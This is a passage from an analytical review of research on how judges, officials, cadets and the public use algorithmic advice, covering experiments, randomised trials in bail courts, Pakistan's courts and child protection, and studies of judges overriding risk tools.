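The results were different for sentencing. Respondents considered a defendant with no record who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, and an adviser recommended 2. Respondents stayed closer to the adviser's figure when it came from a prosecutor or a probation officer than when it came from an algorithm. The researchers suggest that trust in forecasts may not carry over to punishment. However, respondents treated an experienced judge's recommendation much as they treated the algorithm's, so distrust of machines in moral decisions may not fully explain the result. The prosecutor may have had more influence because a plea for leniency is surprising, and therefore more persuasive, from someone whose job is to ask for prison.

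### Why some studies find aversion and others appreciation

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly specialists in human judgment, to predict the outcome of one of their experiments. Participants had to guess how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another, and then received advice from either an algorithm or 48 other people. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice about 0.14 more weight on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants instead gave the algorithm's advice about 0.12 more weight, 0.38 against 0.26.

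The result was similar when people guessed a man's weight from a photograph (0.45 for the algorithm, 0.30 for other people) and when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21). The advice in each experiment was an average of earlier participants' guesses and was identical under both labels. Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation".

The researchers had reason to expect the opposite. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people became less likely to choose an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate on average than the human alternative. People forgave their own mistakes and other people's more readily than the algorithm's. The work became the standard reference for algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the algorithm err either preferred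 it or were indifferent, so the study did not show that people distrust algorithms in general, as later papers claimed.

Timing explains part of the dispute, and another part depends on whose estimate is the alternative to the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues reused one of Dietvorst's tasks, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and let participants choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88 per cent of participants when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66 per cent when it was their own. Much of what looks like aversion to machines may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion, which would also make people discount a colleague's advice.

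The difficulty of the task matters too. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked about 1,500 people in three experiments to estimate how many people were in a photograph. The advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight overall, and the gap grew by nearly 4 points on the harder pictures.

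In the last of the three experiments, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, whichever source it came from, but the weight fell by more than 14 per cent for the algorithm and 11 per cent for the crowd. They could notice the error without being told, because an estimate of 400 for a crowd of 200 can look absurd. People can't spot an error in a risk score this way, because they can't see whether a defendant's risk is 45 or 60 per cent.

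On this evidence, people are most receptive to an algorithm when the task is hard, when they have not seen the algorithm fail, and when the alternative is someone else's opinion. Predicting crime is hard, but a bail judge still has reasons to resist an algorithm's advice. She compares the score with her own reading of the file, and she hears more about bad releases than about needless detentions. If Dietvorst's result carries over to her, a few notorious releases could put her off a tool that predicts better than she does.

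### Officials and the advice they want to hear

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it otherwise. It can go unnoticed when average reliance looks reasonable. Suppose an unbiased tool flags 100 minority teachers and 100 majority teachers as weak, and school officials dismiss 60 of the flagged minority teachers and 40 of the others. The officials have followed half of the advice overall, but more minority teachers have lost their jobs.

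Researchers in the Netherlands tested for automation bias by showing participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no sign of the bias.

In the next experiment they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. The bias lay in how participants used the advice, so an agency that checks only its algorithm for bias would miss it. The same problem would arise with advice from human experts.

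The researchers repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find the pattern. They ran it soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority's use of an algorithm had discriminated against families with foreign backgrounds, and they suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but civil servants might also differ from the public for other reasons, such as their training or because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The test can't separate these explanations or show whether any extra alertness lasted.

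### Cadets and aircraft

Critics fear that military officers, unlike sceptical lawyers, will accept whatever a targeting system tells them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

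An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice and instead counted how often people switched their answers. Cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that it was still in testing, and whether the adviser was a machine made little difference to them. Members of the public switched about equally often in every condition. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, the public gave up a correct identification for an AI system's wrong one in 9 per cent of trials.

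Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better calibrated trust, and credit this partly to the cadets' military training, though they admit they can't prove it. The cadets' lower switching rate has simpler explanations. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is usually right has less reason to switch, whatever they think of AI. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar.

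The cadets' response to the testing label is better evidence of good sense, but it shows only that they responded sensibly to a claim about quality. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the adviser labelled well-tested was no more accurate than the one labelled untested. In the field, a unit would need to know that such a claim was true, and a supplier's assurance would presumably sway the cadets just as much.

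Asking participants how much they trust AI would not have revealed these results. On a scale of general trust in AI from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59. The cadets were more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

### Analysts and forecasting machines

Logg and colleagues compared how 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public used advice. Most of the professionals were US government employees or contractors, and their field includes analysts who forecast events for a living. Both groups estimated a man's weight and forecast three events of 2016 and 2017: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in a year, whether a Western country would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave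 the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people, while the public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

Logg and colleagues conclude that the experts' forecasts were less accurate because they gave the advice too little weight. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from three questions and the advice was poor on one of them. The advice put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12 per cent, and they were imposed two days before the deadline. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a wrong forecast made with certainty. For a yes-or-no event it is twice the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so the sanctions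 advice scored 2 × 0.88² = 1.55. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, which makes an average of 0.68, worse than the 0.5 an analyst would have scored by answering 50 per cent to all three questions.

Still, the security professionals cared surprisingly little where advice came from, given that the legal professionals did care. Expertise alone evidently doesn't determine how people treat an algorithm. The security professionals made forecasts at work more often than the public did and may have seen these questions as their own area of expertise, while few paralegals routinely estimate the chance of a felony within two years.

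Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events. Participants' preferences for human or algorithmic advice varied with the subject, but did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

One way around the problem is to have software, rather than the analyst, weigh the forecasts. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combine human and machine forecasts. In one of these systems, SAGE, 1,085 people worked on 398 real questions over eight months. Users could see machine forecasts before making their own, and the software then pooled human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records. The pooled forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group with no machine predictions. Skilled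 forecasters who saw the machine's predictions also did better than those who saw only historical data.

This arrangement differs from hybrid decision-making in courts because software, not a person, produces the final number. It also depends on feedback: SAGE could learn whose forecasts deserved more influence because the outcome of every question eventually became known. The selective labels problem rules out the same method for bail judges. An official also still has to decide what to do about an analyst's forecast.

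### When a score changes what people care about

Weight of advice measures how far advice moves a person's risk estimate, but advice may also change the decision without changing the estimate. Suppose two people both believe that a defendant has a 40 per cent chance of being arrested again, one after seeing an official risk score and the other without seeing it. If the first detains him and the second releases him, the score has changed how heavily the first person weighs risk against the defendant's liberty, and comparing their estimates would not reveal this.

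In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had 2,140 lay participants decide on either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements, with or without a risk assessment. In the bail cases, participants with the assessment reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, the assessment made participants more cautious overall, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. The assessments improved participants' predictions, but these changes in how they weighed risk worked against that benefit.

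Green and Chen's results suggest that showing people a risk estimate can change how much weight they give to risk, perhaps by making it more prominent than considerations such as a defendant's job or a family's leaking roof. An official who introduces such a tool may therefore influence decision-makers' values even if she thinks she is only supplying a fact. The participants were members of the public, however, and statutes and long habit might keep judges' priorities more stable.

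The effect may help to explain why people and machines working together so often fall short of expectations. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, as a bail judge does, while combinations tended to gain in creative tasks such as writing.

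They also found that the combination tended to beat both partners when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. This fits the arithmetic of overrides, since a better algorithm is harder to improve on. The result is an average over very different tasks and systems tested by mid-2023, so it can't settle whether a particular tool will help. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that adding a person to an accurate system, or a system to a capable person, is bound to help.

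### Decisions with nobody at the other end

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. The security professionals who forecast well improved their chances in a raffle for an iPad, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark. Participants who decided whether to detain imaginary defendants never had to answer to a family or the press. Judges may follow a score partly to protect themselves from blame, and these participants had no such reason to follow one.

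The cases were also less detailed than real ones, which removes most of what a person could add. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues chose defendants with COMPAS scores from 3 to 8 on its ten-point scale, to avoid obvious cases, and described each in a few lines. At a real hearing, the defendant's employer may attend and a defence lawyer may dispute the score, and a judge with that extra information might rightly rely on the score less. She might also have only two minutes per case and a long list of defendants, and so rely on it more.

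To calculate a weight of advice, researchers need an estimate that the participant made before seeing the advice. A judge usually sees the score along with the rest of the file, without first committing to an estimate. A participant who has written down 40 per cent may feel bound to defend it, in which case the experiments understate how much a score would influence someone who starts with no figure.

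A twelve-minute experiment measures people's first reaction to an algorithm, but officials may use the same tool for years. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues note that people who work for long periods with autopilots or factory robots come to trust them more, sometimes too much, while Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing mistakes. An official will see hundreds of uneventful cases and an occasional bad one, and a single session can't show which affects her trust more.

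## Randomised trials in courts and child protection

Randomised trials use real cases, and the decisions affect the people involved. Researchers randomly choose which cases reach the official with an algorithm's advice, and the official decides all of them. Comparing places that use a tool with places that don't could mislead, because a county that buys a risk score may also be hiring judges, or its crime rate may be falling. Random assignment spreads such influences evenly over the two groups, so if the results differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference. The design also works where the law requires a human decision, since the algorithm only advises.

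### Measuring a change in errors

Despite the selective labels problem, Ben-Michael and colleagues can measure the change in needless bail orders. Random assignment makes the groups with and without advice alike, so each additional harmless person the judge releases is one fewer who faces bail. To include the releases that go wrong, they score a case +1 if the person is released and arrested again, −1 if the person is released and not arrested again, and 0 if the judge orders bail. The average score with the advice minus the average without it is the change in the judge's error rate.

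Suppose judges without the advice release 610 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 110 of them, while judges with the advice release 650 of 1,000 and police rearrest 120. With a mark of +1 for each released defendant who is rearrested and −1 for each who is not, the totals are 110 − 500 = −390 without the advice and 120 − 530 = −410 with it. The advice has therefore prevented 20 errors per 1,000 cases, because ten more releases went wrong but thirty fewer people faced needless bail. Someone who thinks a needless bail order is half as bad as a release that goes wrong can replace −1 with −½, which reduces the gain from 20 to 5.

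### One judge in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge decided all 1,891 first-arrest cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*.

At a defendant's first appearance, the judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which needs no deposit. Some defendants pay the bail and go home, while some with a signature bond stay locked up because another authority wants to hold them. An error in this trial therefore means needless cash bail or a signature bond followed by a new arrest.

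The judge went against the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in just over 30 per cent of cases, usually because the PSA was harsher. Seeing the PSA's advice raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, plus or minus four, but did not change the judge's error rate.

The judge apparently did pay attention to the PSA, but following its advice brought no visible benefit. The small number of changed decisions helps to explain why. Suppose the advice moved the judge towards the PSA's answer in 6 of every 100 cases and never away from it. Errors would then have fallen by 6 per 100 if the PSA was right every time, and not at all if it was right half the time. These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and random variation could easily hide a reduction of one or two errors per hundred.

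Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the PSA alone would have imposed needless bail on substantially more people than the judge did. The difference in releases that end in a new arrest was generally too uncertain to show which did better, so the judge's advantage over the PSA depends on how much weight needless bail is given.

The researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is an old model now, but a newer one might not do much better, because a few facts about age and criminal record leave little to reason about. The judge could also draw on a hearing.

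### Paper files in Utah

In Utah, where judges decided from paper files, the trial covered 9,855 first-arrest cases in four counties. It randomised defendants rather than cases, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. It excluded people with out-of-state criminal records the software could not read. Defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a score.

Imai and colleagues report how often the judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendations. The figures are percentages of all cases in each group, and the last row is 100% minus the other three rows.

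| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases, PSA recommends release | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Judge releases, PSA does not recommend it | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Judge requires bail, PSA recommends release | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Judge requires bail, PSA does not recommend release | 29.0 | 30.3 |

The PSA recommended release without bail for about two-thirds of defendants, but judges who had not seen its advice released only 18 per cent, and those who had seen it released about 24 per cent. Agreement with the PSA rose from about 42 per cent to 48, almost the same rise as in Dane County.

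Imai and colleagues also give the share of people in each category who were arrested again within two years, so anyone can apply the marking method to Utah. Per 100 cases, the advice led to about 4.5 more releases without a new arrest, each replacing a needless bail order, and about 0.8 more releases that ended in an arrest. If both errors count equally, the advice prevented a net three to four errors per 100 cases, more than chance would plausibly produce in groups of nearly 5,000. The advice reduced total harm unless a release that ends in an arrest is more than about five times as bad as a needless bail order.

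That rough calculation does not adjust for small differences between the groups, and it makes any tool that tends to recommend release look better than it is. Only about one defendant in six was arrested again, so a judge who rarely releases people can make fewer errors by releasing more of them almost at random. The Utah judges may also have set bail for reasons these figures leave out, such as making sure people came to court.

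The marking method also doesn't count arrests that bail might have prevented. The total rearrest rate, which does reflect them, was about 16 per cent without the advice and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the unclear result that Imai and colleagues got with their triage framework.

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. Both places used the same scoring formula, but the recommendations came from different local tables, and the judges had different habits. In both places the advice moved decisions about six points closer to the local table. Whether that means more bail or less depends on whether the judges were already harsher or more lenient than the table, so a county that wants to use a risk score to reduce its jail population should first check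 whether its judges are harsher than its own table.

The contrast might also reflect what the judges knew. The Utah judges had a file with little in it, so they had little information of their own to set aside when they followed the advice, while the Dane County judge had seen the defendant in court. Since the two trials differ in both respects, they can't show which difference matters more.

### A drafting assistant for Pakistan's judges

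*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a trial of an AI chatbot in Pakistan with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and more than two million pending cases. The researchers built the chatbot, JudgeGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, it searches 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

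The trial randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the tool with a course on how to use it, 180 to receive the tool with a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course. The first group was much larger because the country's judicial academy wanted more judges to take the targeted course. That course ran for six evening sessions over three weeks, and its teachers repeatedly had judges check the tool's answers against the sources.

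Compared with judges who had no access, those who took the targeted course, which taught what the tool was good for, logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts. Those who took the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent 25 more prompts. But stated trust, measured as support for using such tools on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by about 0.2 among judges with access, whichever course they took.

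The trial's best-known result, that courts resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, comes from comparing districts rather than the trial's three groups. Official statistics count cases by district, not by judge, and the available years ended in 2024, before the judges without the tool had taken their course. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first round of targeted training, in March 2024. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than one with no trained judges.

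That gain looks surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3 per cent while their colleagues worked as before, each trained judge must have resolved nearly a third more cases, yet they sent the tool only about five prompts a week on average. They may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or the estimate may be too high. The judges had also volunteered, so a district's share of trained judges could partly reflect how keen its judges were, as well as chance. In the trial's favour, districts with many and few trained judges looked alike beforehand, and trained judges did not report longer hours.

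Mehmood and colleagues checked whether resolving cases faster had lowered the quality of decisions. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because they had data only on appeals within the trial courts, and higher courts may take years to rule.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 written opinions that judges had submitted during the courses. A GPT model compared opinions by the same judge from before and after the training, without being told which was which, on clarity, facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later opinion better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73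 per cent).

A model might still favour prose that another model has polished. Lawyers may like polished prose too, so their agreement only partly answers this worry. The opinions were also submitted through a course, so they may not be typical of a judge's work. Length, readability and the number of legal arguments barely changed, and the researchers found no increase in biased language about women or religion. Overall, quality does not appear to have suffered.

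None of these measures shows whether judges caught the tool's mistakes. In the chat logs, judges sought information in nearly 60 per cent of prompts, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the tool to carry out something they had already decided. In another fifth, they left more to the tool, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little input of their own. The targeted course moved judges towards editing and summarising, where they can check the output against a text they already have, and away from open legal questions, where a confident wrong answer is harder to spot.

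### A risk score for child-protection teams

Injuries in hospital records are less open to dispute than the quality of a court ruling. Hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not a social worker visited the family, so a trial that uses these records largely avoids the selective labels problem. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) linked hospital records from all of Colorado to a trial in one of its counties, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of abuse or neglect. The teams send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases.

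The county's algorithm predicts the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years, and converts it into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance of less than half a per cent, and a score of 20 means a 48 per cent chance. The score is based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and ignores the new report, so the team always has information that the algorithm doesn't use. If there is a clear allegation that a child with no history has been sexually abused, state law requires an investigation, however low the score.

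The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each household to have its score shown to the team or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams noted the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one.

Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group, and the corresponding figure was about 5 in 100. The share of children with extremely high values on the index was 60 per cent lower. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index or the comparison of extreme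 values.

All six measures fell, but none of the results is overwhelming. In an August 2025 version, Grimon and Mills lowered their estimate of the reduction in injuries to 29 per cent. There was no detectable change in how often people reported the same children again or how often the agency removed them, though the trial was too small to detect even large changes in removals.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children from poor families came to more harm than others. With it, the gaps shrank by roughly half or more, but the change could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported the combined reduction as highly significant, but the authors have since traced that result to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables.

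Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. However, the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The tool may well have corrected an unfair pattern, but another county would need to repeat the result before anyone could rely on the size of the effect.

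### Better decisions without following the score

Strangely, the Colorado teams were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones, whether or not they could see the scores. The total number of investigations did not change. Someone who measured reliance by how closely decisions tracked the score would have concluded that the tool had no influence.

Yet the teams chose better when they had the scores. Among children they decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later had less harm recorded in hospital data. Among children they did investigate, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of the group with scores, compared with 6 per cent of the group without.

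Grimon and Mills suggest that the score worked as a summary, putting a family's history, which takes time to look up, into one number so that teams could spend more of the meeting on what the caller had just reported. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Teams with the tool mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often, and used more words that separate past from present, such as "prior" and "new". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion ran past 15 minutes.

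High-scoring children may also gain less from another visit, because the agency often knows them already. It had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. If the teams were weighing what a visit would achieve as well as the danger a child was in, they were doing something close to what Imai and colleagues want a triage score to do.

This explanation fits the data, but the trial did not test it directly. Perhaps any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's past. The researchers also estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but that estimate depends on simulations because no group in the trial left the decision to the algorithm.

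A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened.

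In this trial the score apparently did direct the decisions. Some of the fall in later reports may result from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that prompted the first report. That makes later reports a less independent measure than hospital records. Still, two trials in different agencies now suggest benefits for children, whereas the Dane County trial found no improvement in accuracy. Officials in both child-protection trials had case information beyond the score, but so did the Dane County judge, so extra information alone can't explain why advice helped in child protection and not in court.

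### How much advice a trial gives each judge

The Dane County trial covered 1,891 cases but only one judge, so it provides a good deal of evidence about how that judge used the tool and very little about how others would. Another judge might follow its advice uncritically or never open it, and adding more cases before the same judge would not reveal this. The Pakistani trial included hundreds of judges, but they volunteered, and judges who distrust AI were presumably less likely to do so.

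When the same judge decides some cases with advice and others without it, the analysis assumes that seeing a score in one case doesn't change how the judge treats the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes several ways this assumption could fail. A judge who sees scores in only half of her cases might ignore them to treat all defendants alike, but come to depend on them if she saw them in every case.

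Suppose that when a judge and the tool disagree, she gives way out of habit, and that the rate at which she does so rises steadily from 20 to 60 per cent as the share of her cases with advice rises from none to all. Suppose also that following the tool every time would raise her rate of bail orders by 30 points. In a trial that shows her the advice in half her cases, she gives way 40 per cent of the time, and the researchers measure an effect of 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. If the county then adopts the tool for every case, the effect will be 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. If she instead tires of the warnings and follows them less often as they become more frequent, the trial will overstate the effect of full adoption.

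The Dane County researchers tested whether one case influenced the next and found no significant evidence that it did. But their test reshuffled the order of the cases while keeping the share with advice at one half, so it could not detect whether judges respond to that share. Simulations with the Dane County cases and imaginary judges suggest that the problem could be large. Changing how the advice was spread among the judges altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The imaginary judges' behaviour was built into the model, however, so the simulations show only what could go wrong, and real judges may behave differently.

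The remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see advice, some never do and some see it part of the time. This takes many judges, which is probably why bail trials have not done it. The Pakistani trial comes closest, because each judge either had the tool or didn't. In Colorado, the same pool of workers handled families with and without scores. Grimon and Mills found no sign that working with the tool had changed how teams treated families without scores, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

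Trials are also too short to show much about how reliance changes over a career. In Colorado the benefit was similar for children who entered at any point in the first three quarters of the trial, but there was none for those who entered in the last quarter, perhaps because the researchers had less time to observe their hospital visits. When the trial ended, the county made the tool available for every family, which left no comparison group to show whether teams would still use the score well once it became routine.

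## Records of how officials follow or override deployed tools

Once an agency gives a tool to every official, as the Colorado county did when its trial ended, researchers have to rely on records of the tool's score and advice, the official's decision and the outcome. These records cover more cases than a trial does, often over several years, and show how officials work outside an experiment. But nobody has assigned the cases at random, so a judge whose decisions turn out worse than another's may have had harder cases.

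Researchers therefore look for cases where chance or an arbitrary rule determined which judge or what advice a person got. A court may send defendants to whichever judge is on shift, so that strict and lenient judges see similar people. A tool may give different advice on either side of a cut-off, so that people with almost identical scores get opposite recommendations. Or a legislature may change the advice for only some defendants, so that researchers can use the rest to estimate what would have happened without the change.

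### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses a shift rota to study overrides in 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. Between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

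The judges released anywhere from just over 70 per cent of defendants to more than 95. A lenient judge may see more arrests among the people she releases, however well she predicts, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they set her against a rule that releases the 80 with the lowest scores. Let M be the share of her released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, and let M_A be the share under that rule. The effect of her discretion is then

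Δ = M − M_A

Δ is zero for a judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier but wants to release more people, and positive for a judge who chooses worse than the algorithm. Counting right and wrong overrides, as when calculating whether a human and an algorithm together do better than either alone, would not distinguish these two judges.

M_A is hard to measure because the judge has jailed some of the 80 people whom the rule would release, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers took everyone with a score below a given cut-off. The rota gives each judge a similar mix of these people, but the judges release different shares of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, drew a line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent, where no outcomes are missing. For defendants whom the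 tool would release, the line reached a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent. The researchers then repeated this for other cut-offs.

Using the rota, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Without it, they could have said only that the share who did worse lay between 0 and 98 per cent, depending on whether all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or all would have behaved badly. On average the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of the judges apparently did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, though the margin of error is about 28 points either way.

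Of the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again, yet the researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, both figures can be right only if the 17 per cent they jailed had a risk of about 9 per cent, which would mean the judges were jailing the safer people. However, the 14.7 per cent estimate depends on extrapolating beyond the release rate of any real judge. If it were one point higher, which is well within its margin of error, the risk of the jailed defendants would be about 15 per cent. It is safer to conclude that these judges were poor at telling high-risk defendants from low-risk ones.

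When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weighting matters because the judges may not have been aiming simply for low misconduct. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might still care more about violence than about missed court dates. In separate comparisons by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

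Another problem is that the records identify overrides by whether the defendant was detained. If a tool recommends release and the judge sets bail she thinks the defendant can pay, but he can't, her decision is recorded as an override. Some judges who appear to have misjudged a defendant's danger may therefore have misjudged what he could pay.

These judges also had little chance to show how well they could decide with better information. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail, and the judge typically asked him nothing.

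### What the better judges attended to

The researchers split the judges into those who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm and everyone else. Some judges in the second, "better" group may also have done worse than the algorithm. The differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge's record in the first half of her cases predicted her record in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

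Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same scores and for people with similar criminal records. Experience, sex, race, party and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The weaker and better judges responded differently to facts that the algorithm ignores. The weaker judges were much more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose reports mentioned violence against an adult or listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although these are signs of risk. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use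 and the defendant's finances.

The weaker judges also seemed to react more after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over their next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not change. Each estimate could be off by about four points, so the contrast is suggestive at most. Among all the judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants.

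Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that such a case might instead increase public scrutiny of lenient judges, making it riskier for judges to release anyone. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which would fit either explanation.

The better judges set money bail less often and imposed other conditions more often. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions. This complicates the comparison with the algorithm, because part of their advantage may come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. If supervision keeps some people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at choosing whom to release.

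### Advice in an election year

If judges override the algorithm carelessly, they might do better when the public is watching. The same three economists tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, using almost 39,000 bail hearings. They compared 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not. The two groups had very similar cases.

Just before the vote, judges up for re-election more closely followed advice to detain, but misconduct hardly changed. A brief shift among 17 judges might not show up in the misconduct figures, so the study can't rule out a modest gain.

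### Kentucky adds advice to an existing score

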